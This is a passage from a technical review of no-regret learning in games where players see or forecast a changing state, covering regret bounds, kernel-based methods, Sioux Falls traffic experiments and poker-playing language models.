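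Their regret bound is of order T^(2/3), because the learner has to keep trying both actions. The bound falls to order √T when the benchmark must also try each action with some minimum probability. Both bounds assume that the errors are too small to change which action is better. Without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to T. In one example, the two actions differ by 0.4 and the reading points to the better one only 60% of the time. Even a learner who knows all the weights loses an average of 0.16 per round.

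### Too many states

With five routes and 10,000 mornings, the full-information bound √(2mT ln K) reaches 10,000 at about 3,100 states, and from there it guarantees nothing. If the state is an exact temperature, it may never recur, in which case contextual regret becomes dynamic regret. Capitaine and colleagues note that regret can grow in proportion to T unless one restricts the benchmark's rules.

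The usual restriction is that the benchmark must respond similarly to similar states. Smooth costs aren't enough, because other drivers can behave very differently on two mornings with almost the same temperature.

Suppose a state consists of q measurements between 0 and 1. The driver divides each into intervals of width ε, which makes about ε^(−q) cells, and keeps one learner for each cell. If the benchmark's strategy changes at a rate of at most Λ as the state changes, treating all states in a cell alike costs her at most about Λε per morning. Her regret is then at most about

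√(2 ε^(−q) T ln K) + ΛεT.

Balancing the two terms gives a cell width of order T^(−1/(q+2)) and regret of order T^((q+1)/(q+2)). Sessa and colleagues prove this rate for a version that creates a new cell only when a state is far from all earlier ones, so regions where no state occurs add no regret. No algorithm can achieve a better rate under such assumptions, even with full information. The table leaves out constants.

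| Measurements in the state | Growth of regret | Mornings until the bound is 0.1 per morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | 10 million |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 1 trillion |
| 76 | T^(77/78) | 10^78 |

The last row matches a road network that Sessa and colleagues use, in which the state lists the capacities of 76 roads.

### Sharing data between similar states

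Sessa and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, to learn costs from related experience. A situation consists of the player's action, the other players' actions and the state. The method works as follows:

1. After each round, the player observes the state, what the others did, and a noisy measurement of her own reward. In traffic, the number of cars on each road is enough.
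2. She estimates the reward of any other situation from past ones, giving more weight to similar ones. She also calculates how uncertain the estimate is.
3. She adds a margin for the uncertainty and gives these optimistic estimates for all her actions to Hedge, as if she had full information.

With m states, the regret is of order √(mT ln K) + γ√T, where γ measures how much T noisy observations can reveal about the reward function. For common kernels, γ grows only logarithmically with T. The regret depends on the number of actions K only through a logarithm, whereas running a separate copy of Exp3 for each state gives √(mKT ln K). Players in this model see the state before acting, but a player who has only a forecast can use the same method. She records the true state afterwards, so each wrong forecast again adds at most 1 to the regret.

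The kernel shares what the player learns about rewards across states, but the term √(mT ln K) remains because she still has to learn separately how the others behave in each state. That term disappears if states come independently from a fixed distribution and the other players can't see the current one. She can then estimate how each of her actions would have done in the current state against everything the others have played so far. Her expected regret against any fixed rule is of order √(T ln K) + γ√T, however many states there are. This case covers a private state, such as whether her car has winter tyres, but not ice, because the other drivers also respond to the weather.

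### From counting mistakes to measuring distance

Finer cells make wrong forecasts more common. Suppose a thermometer's error is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees. The forecast then falls in the wrong cell on 5% of mornings if the cells are five degrees wide, and on 25% if they are one degree wide. The thermometer is equally accurate in both cases, and most of these mistakes hardly matter.

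When costs are linear in the state, a better measure is the distance between the forecast Ẑ and the true state Z. In the model of Capitaine and colleagues, the cost of action a is the inner product Z · φ(a), where the vector φ(a) also reflects what the other players do. Suppose the player knows these vectors and takes â, the best action for her forecast, while a* is the best action for the true state. Her loss is

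Z · (φ(â) − φ(a*)) = (Z − Ẑ) · (φ(â) − φ(a*)) + Ẑ · (φ(â) − φ(a*)).

The last term is never positive, because â is the best action for Ẑ. Her loss is therefore at most the length of the forecast error times the distance between the two action vectors.

For example, suppose the pass costs 0.3 plus 0.05 per centimetre of snow, and the valley always costs 0.5. If the forecast is 3.8 centimetres and the true depth is 4.2, the driver takes the pass at a cost of 0.51 instead of 0.50. In general, she loses at most 0.05 per centimetre of forecast error. If the forecast is off by 0.4 centimetres on each of 10,000 mornings, she loses at most 200 in total, even though every forecast is wrong.

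A learner who doesn't know the vectors can have a similar guarantee. Guo, Xu and Murphy quote a bound by Yang and Ren for linear rewards, with the state revealed after each action. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order

q√T + √q Σ_t ‖Ẑ_t − Z_t‖.

The sum of the distances replaces L. This sum is of order √T if the error shrinks like 1/√t, and proportional to T if the error stays constant.

A player who knows how large the error can be may also plan for the worst case. Yang and Ren (2021), in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, assume that the true state lies within a known distance of the forecast, and show that guarding against high cost and guarding against high regret can lead to different actions. Suppose the snow may be light or heavy. The pass costs 0.1 in light snow and 0.6 in heavy snow, while the valley always costs 0.5. The valley has the lower worst-case cost, but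 its regret reaches 0.4 if the snow is light, while the regret on the pass is at most 0.1. Yang and Ren give a learning algorithm for each aim. In the long run, each matches the guarantee of a player who already knows the rewards, but the regret caused by the uncertain state remains.

These distance bounds are for a single learner. In a game, they limit what a player loses through her own forecast errors, but not through the errors of others. If another driver's forecast is 3.8 centimetres instead of 4.2, he loses only 0.01 by taking the pass, but his car may make everyone already on it lose much more.

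## What have experiments shown?

Most experiments on learning in games with changing states use a simplified road map of Sioux Falls, which transport researchers have used as a test problem since the 1970s. The map has 24 junctions joined by 76 one-way roads. Each player has a fixed amount of traffic to send from one junction to another and chooses among the five shortest routes.

### When the players see the state

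In *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019), 528 players used a fixed road network for 100 rounds. A random 100 of them used learning algorithms to choose routes, and the rest always took the shortest route. Hedge, which had full information, served as the ideal benchmark. Among learners who knew less, those who estimated the missing travel times from the traffic on each road, with the kernel method described in the previous section, had much lower regret than those who used a version of Exp3. When more players learned, the kernel method and Hedge reduced congestion across the network, but Exp3 did not, because 100 rounds were too few for it.

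Sessa and colleagues then let the roads' capacities change. They generated ten capacity profiles and drew one at random each round, and all 528 players saw the capacities of the roads they might use before choosing. The time needed to cross a road is

(time on the empty road) × (1 + 0.15 (traffic / capacity)⁴).

Driving along a road that is exactly full takes 15% longer than driving along it empty. If the road's capacity halves and the traffic stays the same, the trip takes 240% longer than on an empty road. Capacities ranged from zero to 1.2 times normal, so each profile had about six roads with less than a tenth of their normal capacity. Knowing the state is clearly very useful in such a game.

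Players who used the capacities had lower travel times and caused less congestion than all three alternatives:

- players who always took the route that is fastest on empty roads
- players who used the 2019 method, which ignores the capacities
- players who used an existing algorithm for linear rewards, which even had to know how the capacities were distributed

These results are averages over five runs, which the paper presents as curves.

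Sessa and colleagues tested both methods from the previous section. Evaluating each route under today's capacities against all past traffic worked better than keeping a separate learner for each group of similar capacity profiles. This was true even though the other players could see the state, which the first method's guarantee does not allow. Splitting the data by state therefore led to worse results, at least for players who had a good alternative.

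### When the players have to forecast it

Capitaine and colleagues used the same network to test POMWU, which keeps one optimistic learner per state and follows the learner for the forecast state. They started with one player for each of the 552 ordered pairs of junctions. They then dropped every player whose longest route was much longer than its shortest, because the shortest route is nearly always best for such a player, whatever the state. That left 91 players.

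There were five states, each a copy of the network with a small random amount added to every road's cost coefficient. In each of 20,000 rounds, the players saw ten numbers, which might stand for a weather report, and the state depended partly on these numbers and partly on chance. Each player forecast the state with a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns the numbers into a probability for each state. After each round, the players learned the true state and the expected cost of each of their routes, and updated their models.

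Players who ignored the state and ran a single optimistic Hedge had contextual regret that grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while POMWU's regret grew far more slowly. Given the benchmark, the linear growth is nearly true by definition, but its slope shows that these players would have gained something by adapting to the state.

A large share of POMWU's remaining regret came from rounds in which the state was forecast wrongly, and that share grew as the game went on. This is expected from the comparison with an otherwise identical player who always knows the state, because regret per round falls with practice only when the forecast is correct. Capitaine and colleagues attribute most of the late growth in regret to the forecaster, whose error rate fell only slowly.

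No forecasting rule could have brought that error rate to zero. With the listed parameters, even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be wrong in roughly 3% of rounds, or about 600 times, though the figure depends on the random draw of the coefficients. So if wrong forecasts add any regret on average, POMWU's regret must eventually grow in proportion to T too, just with a much smaller slope.

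Each mistake seems to have added very little regret. Capitaine and colleagues describe the average play as a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of 0.001. By their theorem, this corresponds to a largest regret for any player of about 20 over 20,000 rounds. Allowing a regret of 2 for each of 600 mistakes would give 1,200. One likely reason is that the five states are variations on one map, so a route that is good in one state is often nearly as good in another. Another is that the theory scales losses by the worst possible traffic jam, which makes ordinary differences between routes look small.

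### What the routing experiment leaves out

Every player received the same covariates. Players who train the same kind of model on the same data make the same forecasts unless their models start with different parameters, so the experiment in effect had one shared forecaster. It did not test the harder case for the theory, in which 91 players make wrong forecasts on different days.

Capitaine and colleagues also simplified the congestion formula. In the earlier experiments, the delay on a road depends on the fourth power of the total traffic. Capitaine and colleagues instead add up the fourth powers of each player's traffic, which lets them compute expected costs in a game with so many joint choices. If ten players each send one unit over the same road, the original formula gives 10⁴ = 10,000 and the simplified one gives 10. A player now adds the same amount of delay to a road whether it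 is empty or jammed, so the players affect each other much less than they would in real traffic.

Capitaine and colleagues tested only one rival, the single optimistic learner. They did not run POMWU with perfect forecasts, plain Hedge with one copy per state, or one copy per forecast. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of optimism from that of splitting by state, or show whether a player with a 3% error rate would do better to learn how unreliable its forecasts are.

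All of these results come from one road network, which later work has kept using. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024), for example, uses it to test its own algorithm, with the 2019 kernel method as a baseline. Sharing a network makes results easy to compare, but nobody has shown that they carry over to a different one.

### Evidence from other games

Some evidence from outside traffic also suggests that using the state helps. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) simulates a leader who sees covariates before committing to a strategy and faces five types of follower. Payoffs were random and linear in the covariates. Two algorithms that used the covariates earned significantly more than one that ignored them, whether the covariates were drawn at random or stayed fixed for each quarter of the game. Because the leader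 observed the covariates that set the payoffs, this again tests the value of knowing the state, not of forecasting it.

Handina and colleagues found in their patrol experiments, described earlier, that a forecaster with four times the error of another gave the ranger a much better payoff. They also tested two intermediate methods, which help explain where the gain came from. All figures are averages over five training runs.

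| How they trained the forecaster | Average error | Ranger's payoff per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| for accuracy | 0.110 | −0.831 |
| for accuracy, keeping only versions that improved the payoff on held-out data | 0.118 | −0.785 |
| for payoff | 0.433 | −0.404 |
| alternating between accuracy and payoff, with the same filter | 0.458 | −0.173 |

Picking the best of several accurate forecasters hardly helped. Training on the payoff did help, but the results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.483 against 0.013 for the alternating method. The players in the Sioux Falls experiment trained their forecasters for accuracy alone, so they may have done worse than they could have. How much worse is unknown, and the ranger's results can't be used to estimate it, because the ranger faced a single opponent who knew the true state.

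### Language models at the poker table

In February 2026, Xia and colleagues tested their poker-playing language models in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The models keep one learner per state, where the state is a hidden regime, such as how the opponents are currently adapting. The simulator labels the state at every decision but shows the model the label only after the model has acted. Xia and colleagues do not explain how the simulator chooses the label, so it is hard to know what the model was forecasting.

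The player was a small model, with about half a billion parameters, trained in three stages. It first imitated expert play. A second model then learned to predict an action's long-run value. Finally, the player trained by reinforcement learning, with the second model's predictions as its reward. The results are in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

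After all three stages, the model won 15.8 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 3.1 after imitation alone. That gap reflects several changes. When Xia and colleagues replaced the learned reward with plain wins and losses, its winnings fell to 6.8, so the learned reward accounts for much of the gap.

A separate comparison comes closer to testing the per-state idea. It uses exploitability, the amount a player could lose to an opponent who knows its strategy, measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

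| How the model used the regime label | Return | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not at all | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| forecast label as an extra input | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| separate learners, chosen by the forecast | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| separate learners, chosen by the true label | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Using separate learners doubled the return compared with giving the same forecast to a single learner, and knowing the true label added only 0.5. But the method in the third row is supposedly the one that won 15.8 in the main comparison, and Xia and colleagues don't explain why it wins 6.3 here.

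They also corrupted the forecasts on purpose:

| Share of forecasts corrupted | Return | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 12.5 |

Every ten percentage points of corruption lowered the model's win rate by a little under 2 big blinds per 100 hands. A regret bound with a term proportional to L would lead one to expect such a steady loss per mistake. At 70% corruption, the model did worse than it had after imitation alone. However, Xia and colleagues say they corrupted either the forecast or the signal that conditions the reward model, without specifying which, and only corrupting the forecast would test the theory. They also describe a sweep over forecast accuracy, but the figure they cite for it is missing from the paper.

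Luck strongly affects all these numbers. Results in this form of poker commonly have a standard deviation of 80 to 100 big blinds per 100 hands. Over the 10,000 hands Xia and colleagues report, the standard error of each return would be 8 to 10. The gap between 15.8 and 3.1 is then about one standard error of the difference, unless they played many more hands or replayed the same deals. Their table of main results gives no standard errors. In another test, the model won 1.5 against five copies of itself, where it should break even on average.

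The Pokémon results are less vulnerable to this problem, but they provide less evidence about regimes. A model with 1.7 billion parameters won 40% of its battles against GPT-4o before training, 61% after imitation and 70% after reinforcement learning. Xia and colleagues did not compare separate learners with a single one in this game.

### How far this tests the theorem

The experiments are a limited test of the theorem. The theorem bounds regret while the players are learning, but the experiments measure how much a trained model wins, and nobody computed the benchmark against which regret is measured. The regimes aren't exogenous either, since opponents adapt to the model's play. Instead of full-information feedback, the model relied on its reward model, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with actual long-run returns (1 would be a perfect ordering). The learners were neural networks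 trained by a method for which nobody has proved the kind of regret bound that the theorem needs. Still, the comparison of separate learners with a single one gives people who train such models a reason to try routing by regime.

The comparison with other language models is weak evidence. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B lost between 5.4 and 8.2 big blinds per 100 hands, but they had no special training for poker and date from 2024, several generations behind current models. Xia and colleagues also tested some newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, in two-player games against Slumbot, a strong poker program. Each played only 100 hands, which is far too few to rank them, and the trained model did not take part.
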